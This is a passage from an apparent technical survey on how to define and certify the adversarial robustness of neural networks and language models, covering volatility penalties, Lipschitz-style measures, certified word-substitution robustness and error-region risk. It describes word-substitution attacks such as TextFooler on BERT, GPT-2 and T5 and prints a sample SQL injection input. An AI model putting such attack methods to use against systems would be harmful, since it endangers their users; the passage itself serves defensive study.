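Even without a guarantee, volatility might predict which models are fragile. Sun and colleagues trained seven language models (versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) on IMDB film reviews and averaged each model's volatility over its layers. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. Volatility explained 35% of the variance in the attack's success, model size and type explained 28%, and all three together explained 48%.

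Sun and colleagues call the correlation strong, but with only seven models, one at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in six. The comparison also depends on the scale of each model's activations, which is as arbitrary as the scale of token vectors.

Training against volatility produces more impressive results. For each batch of training examples, the method picks a layer at random, estimates its volatility by comparing all the pairs in the batch, and adds a multiple of that estimate to the loss. It never searches for adversarial examples, so it runs up to twice as fast as adversarial training with TextFooler and up to three times as fast as ALUM, another form of adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each model labels correctly. BERT-Attack, like TextFooler, is an attack that replaces words.

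| Model | Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with TextFooler | ALUM | Volatility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| BERT | TextFooler | 47.9 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 75.1 |
| BERT | BERT-Attack | 45.2 | 62.5 | 47.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2 | none | 93.6 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| GPT-2 | TextFooler | 63.9 | 64.5 | 49.4 | 87.8 |
| GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | 54.9 | 51.3 | 27.5 | 90.6 |
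| T5 | none | 93.7 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| T5 | TextFooler | 53.9 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 89.3 |
| T5 | BERT-Attack | 39.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 91.3 |

The penalty gives the best result under both attacks for all three models, without lowering accuracy on unaltered reviews. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the models with the penalty trained for 50 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 20. Longer training can't explain all of it, because the ALUM models also trained for 50 passes and did much worse.

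It is less clear that the models became harder to fool in general. Sun and colleagues allowed TextFooler only 300 queries per review. The attack usually makes one query per word to find which words matter, so a long review can use up most of the queries before the attack replaces any words. TextFooler also relies on small changes in the model's confidence to guide its search. A penalty that evens out the losses could make those changes less informative, much as some earlier image defences worked by hiding gradients, and only stronger attacks could rule this out.

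It is also puzzling that, in tests on GPT-2, even a very weak penalty greatly improved robustness, while a stronger one brought no clear further gain. Sun and colleagues suggest that where TextFooler still succeeded, it may have changed the review's true label. That is possible, since a "near-synonym" can reverse a review's meaning, but they did not check this with human readers.

The penalty helped much less on ANLI, a set of questions about whether one text implies another, written by people in three rounds to fool language models. Most scores stayed between 44% and 48%. Compared with ordinary training, GPT-2 gained 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points, while T5 gained 2.1 points in the first round and lost 1.7 in the third. In the third round, BERT rose from 33.8% to 45.3%, but ALUM reached 46.3%.

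The choice of layer also affected accuracy. When the penalty fell mostly on BERT's early layers, accuracy was 87.0% on unaltered reviews and 68.2% under the TextFooler attack. When it fell mostly on the later layers, these figures were 94.8% and 75.1%. Sun and colleagues explain that distances in early layers probably resemble edit distance, which should have little to do with a review's label. So measuring distances inside the network still requires choosing a suitable metric.

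### Why an accurate model passes

Sun and colleagues prove that a model can have low volatility without losing accuracy, but their proof uses the discrete metric, which sets the distance between any two different inputs to 1. The volatility is then the average difference in loss between two examples, which is at most twice the average loss. If a model mislabels 5% of the data and each mistake has a loss of 1, its volatility is at most 0.1. A more accurate model has even lower volatility, regardless of how it behaves on altered inputs.

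They concede that such metrics "trivialize robustness". They also conjecture that the result does not hold in full generality if the hidden spaces must have finite dimension. The hidden layers of real networks have a fixed number of activations, so their dimension is finite. If the conjecture is right, the proof's guarantee of robustness without loss of accuracy does not extend to real networks in general.

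The problem is not confined to the discrete metric. If different examples are always at least m apart at some layer, the volatility there is at most

2 · (average loss) / m.

For a model with a 5% error rate and examples at least 5 apart, this is 0.02. Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks could easily have low volatility even though they misread every digit altered to fool them. Such digits almost never occur in the data, so they have almost no weight in the average.

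Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect against attacks from outside the data distribution, such as strings used to get around a language model's safety training. Researchers could add attack texts to the data, but the measure would then cover only the kinds of attack someone had thought of.

Even attack texts that occur in the data may have little effect on volatility. Suppose a typo turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the loss rises from 0 to 1. If the typo moves the text's representation by 0.5, the pair of texts contributes 2 to the volatility. If it moves the representation by 50, the pair contributes only 0.02. A model whose representation changes a lot can therefore get a better score than one whose representation changes less, although both make the same mistake. In Wang and colleagues' terms, robustness requires that inputs close for the judge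 are also close for the model. Knowledge continuity uses only the model's own distances, so it cannot detect when this condition fails.

For the same reason, a user cannot work out how many edits are safe from the radius in a hidden layer alone. They would also need a limit on how far one edit can move the representation, which again means finding a useful Lipschitz constant, this time for the transformer's first k layers. Sun and colleagues caution that their certificates may not be directly informative for text without a way to convert representations back into inputs. They recommend using the certificates to check whether a change in training has helped.

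### Averages and worst cases near the data

Other researchers stay closer to the Lipschitz condition while still relying on data. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) requires the condition to hold for most pairs of similar inputs. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) requires it for all small changes to the training examples. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) replaces the single constant with a curve computed from pairs of data points. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) measures how much a model's predictions can shift when a prompt changes slightly.

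| Measure | Average over | Worst case over | What a good value establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge continuity (Sun and colleagues) | pairs of examples | – | few random pairs are close at the layer but far apart in loss |
| Probabilistic Lipschitz condition (Mangal and colleagues) | pairs of inputs within δ | – | most of these pairs obey the Lipschitz condition |
| Lipschitz constant near the data (Lassance and colleagues) | – | all changes smaller than r to any training example | outputs change slowly around every training example |
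| Discrete modulus of continuity (Dölz and colleagues) | – | pairs of data points within t | outputs differ little between nearby data points |
| Stability of a language model (Maloyan) | prompts | all prompts near each one | for a typical prompt, no small change shifts the predictions much |

Mangal and colleagues draw two inputs x and x' at random and require that

P( d(f(x), f(x')) ≤ k·d(x, x'), given that d(x, x') ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε.

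With ε = 0.01, at least 99% of the close pairs must satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant k. The remaining 1% can violate it by any amount. Knowledge continuity has the opposite weakness because it is an average, which a single very steep pair can dominate. If 99 pairs have a slope of 0 and one has a slope of 1,000, the average is 10.

Their condition applies only to nearby pairs, which is what Sun and colleagues' theorem was meant to achieve. But two inputs drawn independently from the data are rarely close. Two film reviews that differ by one character are usually copies of the same review, so a model's behaviour on them is weak evidence of how it handles typos in general. A more useful version for text would compare a review drawn from the data with a copy containing a random typo.

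Mangal and colleagues intend the condition for settings without an attacker. They propose checking it by running two copies of the network side by side. A program analysis first finds regions that contain all the violating pairs, and sampling within those regions estimates how likely a violation is. They had not tested the method when they published it.

Against an attacker, a worst case is more useful. Lassance and colleagues call a network α-robust within radius r if

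d(f(x + e), f(x)) ≤ α·‖e‖

for every training example x and every change e smaller than r. This rules out adversarial examples near the training data if α is small enough for the margins there, and it leaves the network free to change abruptly elsewhere. For instance, a classifier that switches labels exactly halfway between two training examples has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its α is 0 up to half the distance between them.

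The condition does not cover new inputs, which are usually further than r from any training example. It is also hard to check. Lassance and colleagues estimated α on CIFAR-10 by adding 1,000 samples of random noise to each of 100 training images. Random noise usually misses the most harmful directions, so the true values may be much higher.

Their estimates did match how well five networks coped with random noise. The two with the lowest values of α were an adversarially trained network and one with a strict global ℓ2 Lipschitz limit. The adversarially trained network had a lower error rate than an ordinary network from the same earlier study on images with common defects such as blur (18.8% compared with 24.4%), but a higher one on clean images (12.8% compared with 5.0%). The network with the global limit had the highest error rate on clean images, 20.9%. Lassance and colleagues argue that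 a global limit is too strict because a classifier's output has to change quickly somewhere between the classes. The networks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

For text, the worst case near the data is sometimes easier to find. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found it exactly for the texts they tested by checking all single edits, without needing a Lipschitz constant.

### A curve instead of a constant

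Even an exact Lipschitz constant can be a poor description of a function. The function tanh rises from nearly −1 to nearly 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Between inputs of −100 and 100, that constant allows the output to change by 200, but the output changes by less than 2. The square root also changes little over long distances, yet it has no finite Lipschitz constant near 0.

The modulus of continuity describes both functions better. For every distance t, it gives the largest change in output between two inputs at most t apart. For the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, it is √t. For a Lipschitz function, it is at most L·t for some constant L, and the smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant.

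Dölz and colleagues approximate this curve by taking the maximum over pairs of data points, which requires only the model's inputs and outputs. They then compare it with the same curve for the correct labels. In classification with one-hot labels, the label curve is 0 up to the smallest distance between two examples of different classes and √2 from there on. A good classifier's curve should stay close to 0 before that distance and reach √2 after it.

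On MNIST, the curves of three well-trained networks matched the label curve with a score of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Before training, the same networks scored about 0.01. However, one of the networks that Dölz and colleagues had designed to fit the data poorly still scored 0.86, so a fairly high score does not prove that a network is good.

The curve computed from the data never exceeds the true modulus, because adding points can reveal larger changes but cannot remove any. Dölz and colleagues prove that the gap between the two at distance t is at most three times the true modulus at a smaller distance r, provided every possible input is within r/2 of a data point. Covering all possible CIFAR-10 images with r = 0.5 would take at least 2^3072 data points. The bound also depends on how much the network's output can change over distance r, which is unknown if adversarial examples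 may exist.

Their result for AlexNet shows how far the steepest slope found on data can fall below the true Lipschitz constant. Among the pairs of ImageNet pictures they compared, the steepest slope was about 0.0106. If that were the true constant, the distortions that fooled AlexNet in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, which had an average ℓ2 size of about 2.5, could move its outputs by only about 0.03, or about 0.12 if the pixels were first rescaled in the usual way. Neither change is enough to overturn confident predictions, so the true constant must be much larger, unless the two copies of AlexNet behave very differently.

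A lower bound measured on data can show that a claimed upper bound is wrong. For a small network that predicts house prices, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound of 134 on the network's Lipschitz constant. ECLipsE, a method meant to give tighter upper bounds, gives 4.10. But Dölz and colleagues found two data points with a slope of 5.22 between them, so 4.10 cannot be a valid upper bound.

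### Stability under changes to a prompt

All of these measures assume that a model gives one output, such as a list of scores. But a language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Maloyan records the model's answer to the original prompt, then feeds that answer back token by token, once after the original prompt and once after an altered one. At each step, he compares the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

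The stability of the model is the average over prompts of

1 − (the largest average divergence for any nearby prompt).

"Nearby" can mean within a certain Hamming, edit or semantic distance. Even a short prompt has millions of neighbours, so in practice people have to search for the worst one. If the search misses it, the model looks more stable than it is.

Averaging over the steps can also hide the most important change. Suppose the model answers a question with "Yes" followed by 199 tokens of explanation, and a small change to the prompt would make it start with "No" instead. The divergence is then close to 1 at the first step. At all later steps, the model continues from the original "Yes", so its probabilities may hardly differ. The average divergence would be about 1/200 and the stability about 0.995, even though the answer has reversed. Maloyan warns that the stability value depends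 on the comparison procedure, so models should be compared only under the same procedure.

For tasks with a definite decision, he uses a simpler measure, the share of prompts for which no nearby prompt changes the decision. If this share is 70%, attacks that stay within the chosen distance can succeed on at most 30% of prompts, assuming the original decisions were acceptable. The bound does not cover attacks that paste long instructions into a prompt, because the result is usually far from the original prompt.

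Both of Maloyan's measures compare the model's outputs with each other rather than with the correct answer, so they count a change in output as instability even when the answer ought to change. A perfect parity classifier has zero volatility but would score 0%, the worst possible result, on his decision measure.

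## Can robustness be defined by what must be preserved?

Some definitions of robustness start from what should stay the same, whereas Maloyan's measures count every change of output. Some list the changes to an input that must not affect its label. Others compare properties of inputs and outputs, or count a changed prediction as a failure only if it is wrong.

### Lists of permitted changes

A film review should keep its label if someone replaces "films" with "movies", but perhaps not if they replace "happy" with "sad". The Hamming distance is one in both cases. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, instead give each word in a text its own set of permitted substitutes. An attacker may replace any number of words, each with a substitute from its own set. The classifier is robust at the text if it labels every resulting version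 correctly. This guarantee can cover versions of a review in which every word has changed without covering the change from "happy" to "sad".

The number of versions grows exponentially with length. Ten words with three options each give 59,049 versions, and the median IMDB review has about 10^31. Jia and colleagues therefore use interval bound propagation, the technique GOOD used to certify low confidence on images. For each word, they record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the vectors of all its options, which gives a box that contains every option. The method then calculates limits on how far each number in the network can vary as the word vectors vary within their boxes. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, the method certifies the text.

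Suppose "good" has the vector (2, 1) and its only substitute, "great", has the vector (3, 0). The box runs from 2 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. If the classifier adds the two coordinates, both words contribute 3. But the box allows any contribution from 2 to 4, because it also contains points such as (2, 0), which is neither word's vector. If the rest of the review contributes −2.5, both versions score 0.5 and count as positive, but the lower bound on the score is −0.5, so the method cannot certify them.

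Jia and colleagues tighten the boxes by transforming each word's vector with a trainable layer before drawing the box. In the example, a layer that adds the coordinates would map both words to 3, and the box would shrink to a point. Without this layer, they could not train a convolutional network to a certified accuracy above 52.2%.

They also derived interval rules for operations common in language models. The smallest and largest products of two intervals always occur at their endpoints, so multiplying the four pairs of endpoints is enough to find them. For example, if one number lies between −1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, their product lies between −4 and 8. In a softmax, a word's weight is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

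Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table shows the results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With added examples of random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
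| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0% for the last network, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the network trained on random substitutions. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, because they widen exponentially with depth. Its own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. The IMDB figure is only slightly above Jia and colleagues' 74.2%, though the two tests may not have allowed the same substitutions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a certification method that works with any model, including those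 that read characters or parts of words.

### Who writes the list?

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) treats robustness as a specification that the classifier must keep its prediction under listed character or synonym substitutions. A program checks whether the classifier meets the specification, but someone still has to decide which substitutions to list.

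Jia and colleagues adapted a procedure by Alzantot and colleagues that builds the list automatically. It takes up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours, using word vectors adjusted to keep opposites far apart. It then uses a language model to reject substitutions that would make the text much less plausible. Alzantot and colleagues had asked people to judge the altered texts, and found that the texts kept their original labels.

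So this approach still uses a distance between words, but people chose it for a purpose and checked the results. They checked only for the tasks they had in mind. One permitted change replaces "best" with "better", which is harmless in sentiment classification but not when the task is to determine whether a reviewer ranks a film first. A mistake in the list also becomes part of the requirement. If the list permits a swap that reverses a review's meaning, training will teach the model excessive invariance.

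A list covers only the changes someone thought to include, and this one leaves out typos, insertions, deletions and paraphrases of whole sentences. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 24,389 have no substitutes, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes to them.

A simpler way to guarantee robustness would be to give a word and all its substitutes the same vector. Jia and colleagues considered this and found that it would destroy too much information. Each substitute would also have to share that vector with its own substitutes, and so on, until 19,122 words had the same vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

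### Comparing properties

For a program that processes files or database queries, nobody can list every harmless change, but a programmer may know which property of the input should matter. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, build the definition around such properties. Let η(x) be the chosen property of an input x, and let ρ(f(x)) be the chosen property of its output. A function f satisfies their condition with constant k if

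d(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · d(η(x), η(y)) for all inputs x and y,

where each side may use its own distance. Formally, a property is the set of everything that shares it. If η ignores the order of characters, for example, then η("ab") is the set containing "ab" and "ba".

Their main example is a simple malware detector. It counts how often the byte "a", which represents a malicious pattern, occurs in a file, and reports only the interval that contains the count (0–9, 10–19 and so on). The input property is the file's contents regardless of byte order, so the input distance is the number of edits needed to turn one file into the other, not counting reordering. The output distance is the difference between the upper ends of the two files' intervals.

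Reordering a file leaves the count unchanged, and one edit changes it by at most 1. A rise from 8 to 9 keeps the count in the same interval, but a rise from 9 to 10 moves it to the next, and the upper end jumps from 9 to 19. One edit can change the output by 10, so the Lipschitz constant is 10.

This constant gives too loose a bound for larger changes. For 100 edits, it limits the change in output to 1,000, but the count can change by only 100, so the upper end moves by at most 100. Gazeau and colleagues add a fixed slack to the condition, and their version describes the detector better, with a constant of 1 and a slack of 9.

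The property has to suit the function. File length would not work here, because ten "a"s and ten "b"s have the same length but fall into different intervals. The input distance would be 0 and the output distance 10, so no Lipschitz constant would satisfy the bound. The property in the example would fail in the same way for a detector that looks for a pattern of several bytes, as real detectors do. Ten copies of "xy" contain that pattern ten times, but moving all the "y"s to the front removes every occurrence.

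Campion and colleagues also discuss SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for a plain value. Entering "3 OR 1 = 1" instead of the user number 3 can retrieve the whole table, because "1 = 1" is true for every row. Campion and colleagues suggest requiring that inputs with similar numbers of Boolean operators, such as OR, select similar numbers of rows. In a table of 10,000 users, the attack adds one operator and 9,999 rows, so it violates the condition for any constant below 9,999.

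Taken literally, however, this requirement also fails for honest users. An existing user number selects one row and a non-existent one selects none, although neither number contains an operator. For the requirement to hold, the output property would have to be the same for "no rows" and "one row".

### Why pre-metrics are enough

A distance that ignores byte order is not a metric on files, because it puts the different files "ab" and "ba" at distance 0. Program analysis also needs distances that depend on direction. Suppose a variable can take the values 0, 1 and 4. An analysis that reports "from 0 to 4" includes two values that never occur, which is imprecise but safe. An analysis that reports only 0 and 1 misses a real value. A distance can count the first error as 2 and the second as infinite. Campion and colleagues therefore require only a pre-metric, in which every point is at distance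 0 from itself.

Some of the most useful Lipschitz arguments do not require a distance to be symmetric or to obey the triangle inequality. The rule that a chain's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants holds without either condition, and the theorem that turns a margin into a certified radius needs neither for the input distance. Other results do need them, including the construction of a classifier from distances to labelled pictures.

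### A constant of zero

A classifier of animal photographs might be allowed to confuse two breeds of dog but not a dog with a cat. Abstract robustness with radius ε requires a chosen property of the output, here the species, to be the same for any two inputs at most ε apart.

Campion and colleagues prove that a constant of zero guarantees abstract robustness at every radius, if the output distance is zero only between identical properties. Conversely, abstract robustness at every radius implies a constant of zero. A constant of zero is generally a stronger requirement than abstract robustness at a single radius. For example, suppose a program accepts only valid ISBNs, which always differ from each other in at least two digits. The program is abstractly robust for a radius of one digit, because no two inputs are that close. But its constant is not zero unless the output property is the same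 for all ISBNs.

Under ordinary edit distance, any two strings are a finite distance apart, so a Lipschitz constant of zero would require every string to have the same output property. Such a constant is useful only if some inputs are infinitely far apart, which Campion and colleagues allow.

Jia and colleagues' list of permitted word substitutions can define such a distance. The distance from one text to another is the number of replaced words if every replacement is on the list, and infinite otherwise. This is a pre-metric, and a Lipschitz constant of zero requires every text to have the same label as all its permitted versions.

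But no useful sentiment classifier can meet this requirement. If "a good film" must have the same label as its permitted versions, and these the same label as theirs, the chain of substitutions eventually leads to "a bad film", unless the language model's check breaks it. The distance from "good" to "bad" is infinite, so the condition does not constrain that pair directly, but it still applies to every step between them. Dropping the triangle inequality for inputs does not prevent this, because if every step preserves the label, so does the whole chain. Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying particular reviews without requiring the altered versions of those reviews to be robust as well.

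### Why such functions do not always compose

Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply when one function follows another. Campion and colleagues' constants may not, because the two guarantees may refer to different properties. Suppose one program copies a file, and its guarantee ignores byte order. A second program returns the file's first byte, and its guarantee uses plain edit distance. Both have a constant of 1 if different bytes are at distance 1. Under the first guarantee, "ab" and "ba" are at distance 0, but running the programs in sequence returns "a" for one and "b" for the other, so the combination has no finite constant.

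The missing step is a conversion between the two distances. If the distance in the second guarantee is never more than t times the distance in the first, the combined constant is at most k₁·t·k₂. When both guarantees use the same property and distance, t is 1 and the constants multiply as usual. In the example, the second distance is 2 where the first is 0, so no finite t exists.

Campion and colleagues turn this into rules for deriving a program's constant from those of its basic commands, extending earlier work on the Lipschitz robustness of programs. They prove that the derived constant is never too small, though it may be larger than necessary. They illustrate the proofs with small examples and report no results on large models.

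They also concede that the ordinary Lipschitz condition could in principle express the same requirements if the distance were tailored to include the property. For the detector, that distance would be the edit distance, not counting reordering. They keep the property and the distance separate so that they can change either one on its own and compare their condition with others in program analysis. This makes requirements easier to state and prove, but it does not help anyone find the right property, which can be as hard as solving the task, just as finding Tramèr and colleagues' perfect distance can be.

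### Counting only wrong predictions

If the correct label is available, a definition can refer to it directly. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three ways to decide whether an altered input x' has fooled a classifier h. One can compare the prediction h(x') with the prediction for the original input, h(x), with the original's true label, c(x), or with the altered input's own true label, c(x'). They argue for the last of these, which they call the error-region definition because the attacker has to move the input into the region where the classifier is wrong. The risk at radius r is

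P( some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x') ),

where x comes from the data distribution.

Suppose the only possible inputs are "I am happy" and "I am sad", which are equally likely, and an attacker may change one word. The table shows how often the attacker succeeds under each definition.

| Classifier | Prediction must stay constant | Prediction must match the original's true label | Prediction must match the altered input's true label |
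|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The first and last definitions rank the two classifiers in opposite orders. Requiring a constant prediction makes the correct classifier look as fragile as possible and the useless one perfectly robust. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that is always correct, such as a perfect parity classifier, has zero risk at every radius because no altered input can make it wrong.

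Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy using the original input's true label, which Jia and colleagues also use in their tests. The three definitions agree if the classifier labels every original correctly and no permitted change alters the true label. This is a reasonable assumption for tiny changes to clear photographs, but not for changes to the sentence "I am happy".

### How far the definitions can diverge

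Diochnos and colleagues measured the difference on a simple learning problem. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the true label is "yes" if every bit in some unknown set is 1. Their learning algorithm starts by assuming that all 100 bits must be 1, then drops every bit that is 0 in a "yes" example.

If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one string in a million is a "yes". A training set of 7,232 strings will almost certainly contain none, so the algorithm never drops a bit. The resulting classifier labels every string "no" except the string of 100 ones, and misclassifies only about one string in a million.

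Changing the classifier's prediction takes about 50 flips on average, because about half the bits in a random string are 0 and all of them must become 1. But making the classifier wrong takes only about 10. Flipping the zeros among the 20 bits that determine the true label changes that label to "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". The constant-prediction definition therefore makes the classifier look five times as robust, because it does not count excessive invariance.

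Diochnos and colleagues also prove a limit for every classifier on every task whose inputs are random bits. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of length n, an attacker who can flip about 1.17·√n bits can make it wrong on half of all such strings. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips.

The proof uses the fact that, among sets of a given size, a ball has the fewest strings within a few flips of it. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones form such a ball. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, and these strings are at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so half of all strings are within about 1.17·√n flips of them. The result does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and Diochnos and colleagues caution that images and other practical data do not follow the uniform distribution it assumes.

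### One flipped bit

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) reports that no non-trivial class of labelling rules is robustly learnable in this sense against even one flipped bit if the data may follow any distribution. In effect, a class is non-trivial if it contains two rules that agree on some strings and disagree on others.

For example, suppose one of two rules labels three-bit strings. The first rule gives "yes" if the first bit is 1, and the second gives "yes" if either of the first two bits is 1. Both give "no" for 000, but only the second gives "yes" for 010. If the data distribution produces only 000, the learner can't tell which rule is right from any number of examples. Whatever label it chooses for 010 is wrong under one of the rules, and under that rule an attacker who flips the second bit of 000 always succeeds.

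The same conflict arises in every non-trivial class. A sequence of single flips can turn any string into any other, so a sequence that starts at a string on which two rules agree and ends at one on which they disagree must include a flip that takes the rules from agreement to disagreement.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) contrasts this with requiring a constant prediction, for which guarantees exist without assumptions about the distribution. In the example, the learner would only have to give 010 the same label as 000. This is easy to learn because the requirement does not depend on the true label of 010, but for the same reason a wrong answer can satisfy it.

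The impossibility does not hold under some assumptions about the data. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* considers distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a factor of α. This is a Lipschitz condition on the logarithm of the probability, much like differential privacy, but it limits the data instead of the model. Under this condition, the rules in Diochnos and colleagues' experiment can be learned robustly from a reasonable number of examples if the attacker can flip on the order of log n bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster.

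The logarithm makes sense because each flip can make a string at most α times rarer. With α = 2 and n = 1,000, log₂ n is about ten, and a string ten flips away from a common one is at least 1/1,024 as likely, so these rarer strings still appear in a large enough sample. Text probably doesn't satisfy this condition with a small α, since changing one letter can turn an ordinary word into one that almost nobody writes.

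A learner can also do better by asking for the labels of strings it chooses. To find out which of the 100 bits matter in the earlier experiment, it could ask about the 100 strings that contain a single 0. If the answer for a string is "no", the bit that is 0 in that string matters. The learner would then know the rule exactly, and no number of flips could fool it.

### A true label for every altered input

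Defining robustness by what must be preserved requires a way to tell whether an altered input should keep its label. For the random bits, a formula gives the true label of every string. For text, someone has to judge each altered version separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, replacing one word of "I am happy" can produce about 150,000 different versions, and a test set usually labels only the original.

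Many of these neighbours have no correct label. "I am Tuesday" expresses no sentiment, so c(x') does not exist and the error-region definition does not determine whether a prediction for it is a failure. Adding the label "none" would require someone to decide which inputs it applies to. Diochnos and colleagues mention altered images so confusing that people might reasonably answer "I do not know".

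They therefore separate the definition of robustness from how people estimate it. When nobody knows the true label of an altered input, people can estimate robustness by comparing the prediction with the original label. This estimate is reliable only if the alteration leaves the true label unchanged, which whoever writes a substitution list also has to judge.
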